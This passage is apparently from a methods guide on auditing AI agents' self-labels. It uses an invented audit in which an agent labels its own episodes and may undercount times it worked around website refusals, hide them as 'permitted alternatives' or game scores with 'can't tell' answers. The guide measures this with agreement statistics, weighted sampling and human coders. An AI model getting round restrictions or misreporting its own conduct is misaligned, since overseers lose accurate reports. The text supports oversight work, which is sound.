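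A hypothetical example shows how such a correlation would affect the shipping audit. Two models each answer the question "Was this a workaround?" wrongly in 20% of episodes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of episodes. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 13%. So when the first model is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer about 65% of the time. Checking the first model against the second would reveal about 35% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

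Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping, because the number of effective judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.8 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Hard items explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. By Kohli's rough estimate, human annotators were about twice as independent, which is a good reason to keep people in the audit.

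The evidence is mixed on how much choosing models from different families helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel the gap was much smaller, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found almost no gap among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

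The low correlations in that study, at 0.07, were between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. Independent errors don't help much if there are too many of them, so auditors need to consider accuracy and correlation together.

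The auditors can measure both on episodes that already have trusted human labels. They mark each model right or wrong on every episode, then correlate the models' marks. Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200 items. Without trusted labels, the auditors can't tell whether models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

### Sampling a rare category

In the invented audit, the agent labeled 400 of 10,000 episodes as workarounds and put the other 9,600 in other categories. If the auditors drew 360 episodes at random from the full set, they would expect only about 14 of those 400, too few to judge the workaround labels. So they draw a separate random sample from each group. The coders check 200 of the episodes labeled as workarounds and confirm 150. They also check 160 of the others and find 10 workarounds that the agent missed.

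The tempting calculation pools the two samples. The coders found 150 + 10 = 160 true workarounds, and the agent had flagged 150 of them, which gives a recall of 150/160, or 94%. This is wrong because the auditors checked half of the flagged group but only one in 60 of the others. Each missed workaround in the sample stands for far more episodes than each confirmed one, so the auditors have to weight each group by its size:

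| | Flagged as workarounds | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the group | 400 | 9,600 |
| Episodes checked | 200 | 160 |
| True workarounds found | 150 | 10 |
| Episodes that each checked one represents | 400/200 = 2 | 9,600/160 = 60 |
| Estimated true workarounds in the group | 150 × 2 = 300 | 10 × 60 = 600 |

The agent caught about 300 workarounds and missed about 600. Its recall falls from nearly 100% to 300/(300 + 600), or 33%, even though the agent, labels and coders are the same.

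Precision is 75% (150 of 200) with or without weights, because it concerns only the flagged group. Any figure that combines the two groups, including kappa and alpha, needs the weights. Auditors should therefore record how many episodes each group contained and how many they drew from each, because nobody can correct a pooled figure later without those numbers.

The same method works with more than two groups. Missed workarounds are more likely among episodes labeled "used a permitted alternative" than among those where the agent stopped, so the auditors could check more of the former and give each group its own weight. They could also make the episodes on which several models disagree a separate group. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending such episodes to human reviewers because they often reveal unclear rules. But the auditors must still check a random sample of the episodes on which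 the models agree, since any mistakes the models all share will be among them.

### How many episodes and coders

The precision of a recall estimate depends more on the number of true cases than on the total number of episodes. In a simple random sample with 100 true workarounds, an estimated recall near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. With 25 true workarounds, the margin is about 20 points. If 9% of episodes are workarounds, as in the invented audit, the auditors would need to check about 1,100 random episodes to find 100 workarounds.

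Drawing from each group separately takes fewer checks, but the 33% recall estimate is still imprecise because it depends on only ten missed cases. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions, puts the true rate of missed workarounds in the large group between 3.4% and 11.1%, which means about 330 to 1,070 missed episodes and a recall between 22% and 48%. If the coders checked 640 episodes from that group and found the same rate, the recall range would narrow to 27–40%. Checking the other 200 flagged episodes would barely narrow it.

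For a rarer category, the sample might contain no missed cases. Finding none in 160 episodes is still compatible with a rate of up to about 1.9%, or roughly 180 missed episodes out of 9,600.

Each coder mistake in the large group also counts 60 times in the estimate. If a coder wrongly labels 2% of ordinary episodes as workarounds, about 3 of the 10 misses found are false, as are about 180 of the 600 estimated from them. At least two coders should therefore label every episode drawn from that group. If a second coder checked only the 10 apparent misses, they would remove false ones but not find any that the first coder overlooked.

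Similar episodes also give the auditors less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 160 episodes came from 40 sessions, four from each, and the correlation within a session was 0.5. The same formula as for correlated judges gives 160 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 64 effective episodes. The simplest remedy is to draw at most one episode per session and account for the number of episodes in each session when weighting.

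No single number of units suits every agreement test. Hayes and Krippendorff work through an example in which five coders rated how competitive a political candidate looked in 40 newspaper articles. Although some ratings were missing, the estimate of alpha was fairly precise, at 0.76 with a range from 0.71 to 0.81. That would comfortably meet a minimum of 0.70 but very probably not one of 0.80. With a rare category, even 100 texts may be too few. In four of the political science studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that changing a single label can then shift alpha dramatically.

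Krippendorff warns that two coders may not be enough, because the group should reflect the variety of people who will have to understand the results. In the shipping audit, those people include the developer, its customers and the website owners, who may have different ideas of what counts as permission. Three human coders, at least one from outside the developer, seems a sensible minimum. They should submit their labels before discussing any episode, and the auditors should calculate agreement from those first labels. The coders can then discuss their disagreements and settle on the trusted label needed to calculate recall.

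## Measuring agreement between the model and the independent coders

To measure how well the model's self-labels agree with the trusted human labels, the auditors in the invented audit draw 200 new episodes at random from the 10,000. They reduce the five categories to two, workaround or not. The human label for each episode is the one the coders settled on after discussion.

| | Agent: workaround | Agent: something else | Total |
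|---|---|---|---|
| Human: workaround | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Human: something else | 2 | 180 | 182 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The agent and the humans gave the same answer in 186 of the 200 episodes (93%). But the agent labeled only 6 of the 18 workarounds the humans found, so its recall is 33%. It labeled 8 episodes as workarounds in total, so its precision is 75%. The earlier sample of 360 gave the same recall and precision after weighting, which this simple random sample doesn't need.

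### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of units on which two coders give the same label. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. An agent that labeled a random 4% of episodes as workarounds, without reading any of them, would agree with the human labels about 88% of the time, because nearly all the labels in both sets would be "something else".

Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all try to remove this chance agreement, using the same basic formula:

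coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The three coefficients are based on different assumptions about chance.

Cohen's kappa assumes that each coder has a personal rate of using each category and that, by chance, the two coders' labels would have nothing to do with each other. The humans used "workaround" for 9% of episodes and the agent for 4%:

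expected agreement = 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.91 × 0.96 = 0.877

kappa = (0.93 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877) = 0.43

Krippendorff's alpha treats the coders as interchangeable. It puts all 400 labels into one pool, of which 26 are "workaround" and 374 are not, and calculates how often two labels drawn from the pool would differ. Krippendorff writes the formula in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

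expected disagreement = 2 × 26 × 374 / (400 × 399) = 0.122

alpha = 1 − 0.07 / 0.122 = 0.43

The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on a different idea of chance. Coders guess only on units that are too hard for them, and when they guess they pick each category equally often. Gwet estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the coders use the categories. If π is the average share of "workaround" labels, here 6.5%, the estimate for two categories is 4π(1 − π), or 24% of episodes. Half of those guesses would agree:

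expected agreement = 2 × 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.122

AC1 = (0.93 − 0.122) / (1 − 0.122) = 0.92

For K categories, the expected agreement is the sum of π(1 − π) over all categories, divided by K − 1.

### Why the results differ so much

Alpha treats 0.122 as the disagreement expected by chance, while AC1 treats it as the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is therefore about 88% under alpha, and the agent's 93% agreement is less than halfway from there to 100%. Under AC1, chance agreement is about 12%, so 93% looks excellent.

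For comparison, a program that answers "something else" for every episode agrees with the human labels 91% of the time without finding any workarounds. Its kappa is 0 and its alpha is −0.04, but its AC1 is 0.90, almost as high as the agent's.

### The dispute over rare categories

Two coders can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described as a paradox in 1990. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains that kappa falls when the categories are less balanced, even if percent agreement stays the same. If the audit sample had contained 93 agreed workarounds and 93 agreed non-workarounds, with the same 14 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.86 instead of 0.43.

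The complaint is stronger if the coder's skill stays the same as well. Suppose a coder gives the correct answer for 90% of workarounds and 90% of other episodes, however common workarounds are:

| True workarounds | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of episodes | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 9% of episodes | 90% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 1% of episodes | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 8% |

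The coder is equally good in every row, yet kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Gwet argues that kappa overestimates how much agreement is due to chance. A coder who reads the log carefully is not guessing on most episodes, so it is odd to count nearly all of the agreement on ordinary episodes as luck. AC1 avoids this problem, and it is still defined when both coders correctly answer "something else" for all 200 episodes. Kappa is undefined in that case because its expected agreement is 100%.

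Krippendorff defends alpha on the grounds that researchers need labels that distinguish between units. If nearly all the units are alike, the coders have few opportunities to show that they can tell the categories apart, and a hundred more agreements on ordinary episodes don't change that. The last column of the table supports this view. When only 1% of episodes are workarounds, 92% of the episodes the coder flags are false alarms, so anyone who relies on the flags has good reason to trust them less.

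For an audit of misconduct, Krippendorff has the better case, because the auditors are labeling episodes to find the rare ones. AC1 would suit someone who wants to know how often a typical label is right, but percent agreement already measures that and is easier to understand. Gwet's side is right, however, that a low alpha or kappa doesn't by itself show that the coders are careless. So the auditors should report how common the category was, and avoid comparing coefficients between samples where its frequency differed greatly.

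### Errors that run in one direction

Of the 14 disagreements, 12 are workarounds that the agent labeled as something else. The agent's count is therefore less than half the human count, 8 compared with 18. None of the coefficients reveals this, as two variations on the table show:

| Missed workarounds / false alarms | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Recall | Agent's count / human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
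| 12 / 2 | 93% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 33% | 8 / 18 |
| 7 / 7 | 93% | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 46% | 13 / 13 |
| 2 / 12 | 93% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 75% | 18 / 8 |

An agent that hides more than half of its workarounds gets the same scores as one that reports more than twice as many as there were. Kappa is slightly lower when the errors balance out. Krippendorff has long objected that, for the same level of agreement, kappa is higher when coders use the categories at different rates.

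Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for positive and negative cases. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positive labels from both coders, which is 12/26, or 46%. Negative agreement, calculated the same way, is 360/374, or 96%. These figures show that agreement is low in the rare category, but they are the same in all three rows of the table, so they don't show the direction of the disagreement.

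The auditors can use McNemar's test, which is based only on the disagreements, to check whether misses and false alarms are equally likely. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the agent probably undercounts workarounds. The counts can't establish why. The agent might favor itself, or it might have misread the codebook.

When they use all five categories, the auditors should print the full table of human labels against agent labels and give recall and precision for each category. If the agent had labeled 9 of the 12 missed workarounds "used a permitted alternative", the auditors would know which definition to examine and which of the agent's labels to check by hand. An overall alpha for the five categories would not show this, and it would also drop if the agent confused "stopped and reported" with "asked permission", which matters less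 for a count of misconduct. The auditors will also need the table later to correct the agent's count.

### Several coders and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two coders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, even if some of them don't label every episode. It compares every pair of labels within an episode, so three coders give three pairs. If one coder's label is missing, the remaining pair still counts. An episode with only one label is excluded because there is no second label to compare.

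The auditors should report one alpha for the human coders and another for the agent against the human labels, rather than combining them all into one alpha. Suppose three human coders agree on all 200 episodes and the agent labels them as in the table. The alpha for all four coders is 0.76, because half of the pairs are between humans who never disagree, but the agent's alpha with the humans is still 0.43.

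A label is missing only if the coder never saw the episode or the software failed to record an answer, so "can't tell" counts as a label if the coder has read the episode. Some researchers drop these answers before calculating alpha, which could let an agent improve its score by giving evasive answers. If the agent had marked 10 of the 12 workarounds it missed as "can't tell", leaving those episodes out would raise its recall from 33% to 75%.

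### Ordered categories and multiple labels

The categories in the shipping audit have no order, so every disagreement counts equally. Risk levels such as LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH are ordered, and rating a HIGH command LOW seems worse than rating it MEDIUM. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a weight and compares the weighted disagreement with what chance would produce. A disagreement of one level counts half as much as one of two levels with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights. Alpha has a similar option for ordered data.

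Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, used simulations to show that weighted kappa suits ordered scales and needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels in the scale. An estimate from so few cases can still be very imprecise.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, recommend counting one-level errors separately from larger ones. They treat one-level errors as disagreements about a boundary and larger errors as misunderstandings of the concept. That is reasonable for school essays, but not for every kind of oversight. Under the default policy of OpenHands, described earlier, mistaking HIGH for MEDIUM lets the command run, while mistaking MEDIUM for LOW changes nothing, even though both are one-level errors. The weight given to an error should depend on what happens as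 a result of the label.

If a scheme allows several labels per unit, the simplest method is to make a separate yes-or-no table for each category. The auditors can also measure how much two sets of labels overlap. Suppose one coder chooses "asked permission" and "worked around the restriction" and another chooses only the second. They share one of the two labels used, so the disagreement is a half. Alpha can use such partial disagreements, but a single value again doesn't show which category causes the disagreement.

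### Thresholds and reporting rules

Krippendorff suggests relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding anything lower. These limits began as a working rule in a 1969 study of television violence that Krippendorff co-wrote. They have no deeper mathematical basis, and Krippendorff advises setting the minimum higher when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences.

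Landis and Koch (1977) named ranges of kappa, and researchers still use their names: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The agent's kappa is moderate on this scale. If someone applied the same scale to AC1, the agent's agreement would be almost perfect, but under Krippendorff's rule the auditors would discard the labels.

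A badly drawn or badly analyzed sample can also move a coefficient past a threshold. The earlier sample of 360 contained far more flagged episodes than a random sample would. The same labels from the same agent give an alpha of 0.667 without weights, just enough for tentative conclusions, and 0.43 with them.

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken proposed reporting rules in 2002, after reviewing 200 content analyses and finding that many gave no reliability figure or relied on percent agreement. They ask researchers to name and justify the coefficient, give the result for each variable instead of an average, and describe how they drew the test sample. They also ask for the number of coders, whether the researchers were among them, how much training the coders had, and where readers can get the codebook. Lombard and colleagues consider a coefficient of 0.90 nearly always acceptable, 0.80 acceptable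 in most cases, and 0.70 sometimes acceptable in exploratory work. They accept lower values for strict coefficients like kappa.

For self-labels, the auditors should add the full table, the share of true cases, the recall and precision for each category, and the exact model and prompt versions. An overseer who needs to find at least 80% of workarounds should require that level of recall and test it directly, because no threshold for alpha can replace a minimum for recall.

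### Confidence intervals by bootstrap

Another sample of 200 episodes would give a somewhat different alpha. The auditors can estimate how different with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the full set of episodes. A program draws 200 episodes from the sample at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates alpha for this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these alphas form the confidence interval.

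For the invented table, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.65. It is wide because alpha depends heavily on the 20 episodes that either the humans or the agent called a workaround. But nearly all of the resampled values are below 0.667, so the auditors can conclude that alpha is below Krippendorff's lower limit, though not by how much. The recall is just as uncertain, at 16% to 56% by Wilson's formula.

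The resampling has to match the way the auditors drew the sample. If they took several episodes from each session, the program should draw whole sessions, since otherwise the interval will be too narrow. If they sampled flagged and unflagged episodes separately, the program should resample each group separately and apply the weights every time. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of episodes. Different human coders might have produced another table, and resampling the same labels can't measure that variation.

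### Human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.43 between the agent and the human coders should be judged against the coders' kappa with each other. If that is 0.90, the agent agrees with the coders much less than they agree among themselves. If it is 0.45, the codebook is probably unclear or the logs are hard to judge, and replacing the agent with a person might not help. The auditors should therefore compare the agent with each coder's first labels, just as they compare the coders with each other. Comparing the agent with the settled label instead would be unfair to the humans, because discussion has already removed some of the errors from that label.

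Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a test that a model passes or fails. It needs at least three human coders, and 50 to 100 units are usually enough. The test sets one coder aside and checks, for each unit, whether the model or that coder agrees with more of the remaining coders. A tie counts as a win for both. The model beats the coder if its win rate is significantly higher than the coder's win rate minus an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test repeats this for every coder and corrects for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the coders.

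The basic test is unsafe for rare categories. Suppose three experts agree on all 200 shipping episodes. The program that never labels anything a workaround ties with each expert on 182 episodes and loses on 18. Its win rate is 91% and the expert's is 100%. The 9-point gap is within the 20-point allowance, so the program passes even though its recall is zero. The shipping agent also passes, with a gap of 7 points.

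Calderon and colleagues noticed this problem in ratings of news summaries, where 89% of the majority ratings on one scale were the top score and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. To correct for it, they weight each unit by the inverse of its label's frequency. With these weights, the shipping agent's workarounds together count as much as all its other episodes. Its gap grows to 34 points, and it fails.

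*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the test that uses alpha instead of win rates. It is designed for data in which different people label different units, as often happens with crowd workers. The test resamples the units, takes three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the replacement increases disagreement by more than 10%. With the three experts who never disagree, replacing one with the shipping agent lowers alpha from 1 to 0.66, so the agent fails without any special weighting. In simulations, about 100 units were often enough.

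Both tests depend on the quality of the human coders. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random labels could pass when the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also warn that the test can't detect errors that the humans and the model share. For example, if the human coders and the agent all treat any page that loads as permitted, the agent will pass easily.

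Xu and colleagues try to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the difficulty of the task. They have two more people label a small sample, then compare those people's error rate with the model's:

share of the model's errors due to the task = human error rate / (human error rate + model error rate)

If both rates are 10%, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task and half to the model. It's hard to see why the share should be half, since equal rates could also mean that the task explains all of the errors. The formula also gives the same answer whether the people and the model fail on the same episodes or on different ones. Auditors who have labels from both can check which errors overlap.

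### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreements remain because the codebook allows two answers. Suppose a website refuses the shipping agent's request for a table, but its terms permit "reasonable automated access" to public data. The agent gets the same numbers from a public feed. One careful coder could call this a permitted alternative and another a workaround. If each coder must pick one label, their disagreement looks the same in the data as a mistake by one of them.

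Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish this forced choice from a response set, in which the coder marks every reasonable label. They prove that forced choices aren't enough to recover the response sets, even if the coders never make mistakes, unless the options include "both are reasonable". For example, two groups of coders could give identical forced choices even though one group saw a clear answer each time and the other often saw two reasonable answers.

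Relying on agreement with forced-choice labels can lead auditors to choose the wrong model. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Models chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed as much as 31% worse than models chosen with response sets. When two labels seem reasonable, people and models may tend to pick different ones, so forced-choice agreement reflects those tendencies as well as accuracy.

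The easiest remedy is to decide whether a public feed counts as permitted and add the answer to the next version of the codebook. For cases that remain open, the coders can mark all the labels they would accept. The auditors then report the human count as a range, from the number of episodes that can only be workarounds to the number that might be. More coders per episode also help. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a decision based on one person's rating differed from one based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items. Adding a "maybe" option made one rating per item as useful for choosing a model as three ratings without it.

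Scoring against response sets can also hide an agent's bias in its own favor. Suppose 20 episodes could reasonably be labeled either workarounds or permitted alternatives. Human coders who had to choose would call 10 of them workarounds, but the agent calls all 20 permitted alternatives. The agent makes no errors on these episodes, because the response sets accept either label, yet it counts 10 fewer workarounds than the humans would. The auditors should therefore group the ambiguous episodes separately and record how often the agent chooses the label more favorable to itself.

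## What to expect from language models as coders

In the invented audit, the shipping agent's labels matched the human labels with a kappa of only 0.43. The agent may have been lenient toward itself, or language models may be bad at this kind of coding no matter whose work they label. To tell which, the auditors need to know how well models code material they didn't produce.

Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT labeled the topics, stances and frames of texts better than crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost, as Haman recounts in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026). The same year, Reiss found that a model's labels could change between runs or after a slight rewording of the prompt. Pangakis and colleagues showed that refining the prompt can't replace comparing the model's labels with human ones, so each new task needs its own comparison.

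### Agreement with human coders

Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked one yes-or-no question about each study's texts, such as whether a passage concerned fiscal policy. The three PhD students who answered agreed far more on some questions than on others, with an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

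The models therefore did about as well as people, but the people didn't do very well. Only three of the 14 studies reached an alpha of 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The people were students, and trained coders might have outperformed the models. In four studies with rare categories, the students agreed more than 85% of the time but still had an alpha below 0.45. For example, they agreed 90% of the time on whether texts raised commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. The shipping agent's results were similar, with 93% agreement and a coefficient of 0.43, although the students weren't labeling their own work. A low coefficient in a rare category is therefore weak evidence of self-leniency. The direction of the agent's errors is better evidence, since 12 of the 14 went the same way.

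People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched a student's label 89% of the time if the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time if they didn't. Two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous, and 25% of the time on texts where the students disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. When they rewrote one vague codebook, the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

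*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared models with two people experienced in coding humanitarian interviews. The two coders labeled the main unmet need in 150 transcripts, using nine categories such as food, physical safety and "other". Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94, and a lead researcher settled the few disagreements. The researchers then gave the same codebook to 46 configurations of 20 models and took each configuration's most common answer from seven runs. By Krippendorff's thresholds, 32 configurations were reliable, six were good enough for tentative conclusions and eight were unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an alpha of 0.92, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, at 0.17.

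Some models needed extra reasoning to do well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 without it and 0.84 with it, which moved it from unreliable to reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 0.82 to 0.85.

These transcripts may have been easier to code than real interviews because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from outlines that specified the main need. The researchers also had an interest in good results, since three of the six work for the company behind KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that offers AI coding. However, they published the scores of all 46 configurations.

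Both studies suggest that a good model will agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other. If the human coders in the shipping audit agree with each other at a kappa of 0.85, a capable outside model should agree with them at a kappa near that. If a self-labeling agent then reaches only 0.43 on the same episodes, the general weakness of models would not explain its low score.

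### Why some published scores are higher

Haman tested 59 inexpensive models on 1,000 invented social media posts about research papers. The models classified each post as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a description of procedure. The ten best models matched the reference labels at least 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, matched them 80% of the time on the half of the posts that was balanced across categories.

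However, the reference labels came from three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept only the posts on which all three agreed and was the only person to review the labels. The scores therefore show how often a cheap model matches three expensive ones on posts clear enough for all three to agree. If the three shared a mistake and Haman missed it, a model that made the same mistake was scored as correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the posts, which may have raised related models' scores, and Gemini models took the top four places. Haman doesn't present the scores as evidence that models equal trained human coders. The shipping auditors could also raise their scores by dropping every episode on which the coders disagreed, but they would lose the cases they most need to examine.

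*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compared OpenAI's models with human labels on more than 1,000 yes-or-no tasks from over 300 public datasets. The best models had a median accuracy of 85%, and on half of the tasks they scored between roughly 70% and 95%. On the worst tenth of tasks, accuracy was around 50% or lower, which is no better than a coin toss if yes and no are equally common. Poor human labels may explain some of those failures. Still, an auditor can't predict from the median how accurate a model will be on a new task.

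Asirvatham and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with individual human raters on 23 scales. They correlated each person's ratings with the other raters' average, and GPT-5's ratings with the human average. GPT-5 did better than the typical person on 13 scales, worse on three and about the same on seven. However, 21 of the scales were for rating countries' political institutions in particular years, and GPT-5 answered from memory without reading a text. On the only two scales that involved coding text, GPT-5 did better than people on politeness and slightly worse on formality. Two of the three researchers did the work while at OpenAI.

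### Where model coders do worse

Sarcasm was the hardest category for the 59 models Haman tested. Their average recall was 52% for sarcastic criticism and at least 93% for every other category. Only 12 models recognized the sarcasm in a post that praised a study for a result that held up in every analysis, as long as participant 12 stayed in the sample. The best models caught nearly all the sarcastic posts, so they can now code this kind of latent content, at least in short English texts.

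The results were worse in Bengali. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), four models labeled social media posts and often fell back on a default label. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several coders, was 0.56 for sentiment but almost zero for sarcasm.

In the humanitarian transcripts, models had trouble with needs that people express indirectly. Marston and colleagues examined errors by 14 reliable models, and 13 made disproportionately many on physical safety. Six correctly labeled fewer than 80% of the 19 transcripts about discrimination. They tended to record the service that someone had been refused, such as medical care, and miss that discrimination was the reason. One of the six, OpenAI's o4-mini, had an overall alpha of 0.90, so a model with high overall reliability can still do poorly in the category that matters most.

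The researchers had set a score above 91% as the mark of a strength, and none of the 14 models scored that high on the "other" cases. Models tended to choose the nearest listed category instead of "other". In the shipping audit, a model might label behavior that nobody foresaw as "used a permitted alternative". Reading every episode labeled "other" wouldn't reveal those mislabeled episodes.

Rare categories can make models look more consistent than they are. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models received identical prompts and marked whether answers contained each of three kinds of treatment advice. Their average kappa was 0.12. On the category "Resource", they agreed most of the time because all three almost always marked no, but they disagreed about which answers should be marked yes. Two models in the shipping audit could likewise each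 label 4% of episodes as workarounds but choose largely different episodes.

Evidence on tasks that need expert knowledge is sparser and mixed. On municipal finance, the models that Bermejo and colleagues tested came closer to the experts than students did. But Haman's review cites work by Goodall and colleagues (2026) in which models labeled hundreds of ethnographic excerpts and fell far short of the level needed for dependable automation. This was true even for features on which human coders agreed strongly, so good human agreement doesn't guarantee that a model will do well.

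Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on four educational coding tasks and found that GPT-5 made fewer errors on all of them. They estimated that nearly all of the improvement was in errors specific to the model, while errors due to ambiguity in the task changed by less than one percentage point. This finding can't show that better models won't help with ambiguous cases, because their formula almost guarantees it. If people err on 10% of units and a model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the formula gives a task error rate of 8% before the improvement and 7.5% after it, regardless of which units the model got right.

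### Reading the evidence or guessing from cues

A model can choose the right label for the wrong reason. Asirvatham and colleagues call it shortcut inference when a model infers a quality from something correlated with it. For example, a model might rate a speech as pro-environment because the speaker sounds left-wing. This shortcut would often give the right answer, so comparing the model's labels with human labels might not expose it.

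To test for shortcuts, the researchers had a model write 1,000 speeches for British Labour politicians without any environmental content, then added a pro-environment paragraph to each. Without the paragraph, the speeches had an average pro-environment rating of 2 out of 100, even though they scored 94 for being left-wing. Adding it raised the pro-environment rating to about 94. In a harder test, a model removed environmental passages from reports on business rules in US counties. The ratings for strict environmental regulation fell by 81%, and the researchers attribute much of the remaining rating to passages the model missed. They propose a correction that subtracts the stripped text's rating from the original rating and adjusts for any evidence left behind.

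The speeches were an easy test because the evidence was either in a clear paragraph or absent. Models may rely more on cues when the evidence is weak. In the humanitarian study, some models applied an education label to transcripts that mentioned children, even when nobody had talked about schooling. This was more common among the weaker models.

The shipping auditors could run a similar test on episodes that a model labeled as workarounds. They would delete the requests that used the unapproved route and leave the rest of the log unchanged, including the refusal and any mention of tokens. If the model still chooses "worked around the restriction", it is probably responding to the surrounding text. They could also keep the requests and change only the tone of the agent's final report, from apologetic to confident. The label shouldn't change, because the codebook's definition doesn't mention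 tone.

### Variation between runs, wordings and versions

A model's labels can vary even when nobody has changed the codebook or the episode. One reason is that a model assigns a probability to each possible answer and then draws one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

probability of a label = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all labels

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 assigns a probability of 55% to "used a permitted alternative" and 45% to "worked around the restriction". At a temperature of 0.5, the first label's probability rises to 60%. At zero, the software picks the most probable label, so the output is "used a permitted alternative" every time.

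Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's labels more repeatable, but it doesn't give the model better grounds for choosing them. It can also distort counts. Suppose 45 of 100 episodes really are workarounds, and for every episode the model gives "workaround" a 45% probability and another label 55%. At a temperature of 1, it would report about 45 workarounds, though many would be the wrong episodes. At zero, it would report none, because it would always choose the more likely label.

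Recording only a language model's top answer can leave out a lot of uncertainty. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two businesses, A or B, was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave to A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and it still varied at a temperature of zero because of small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations. A was always the more probable answer, so a record of only the top choice would have shown perfect consistency.

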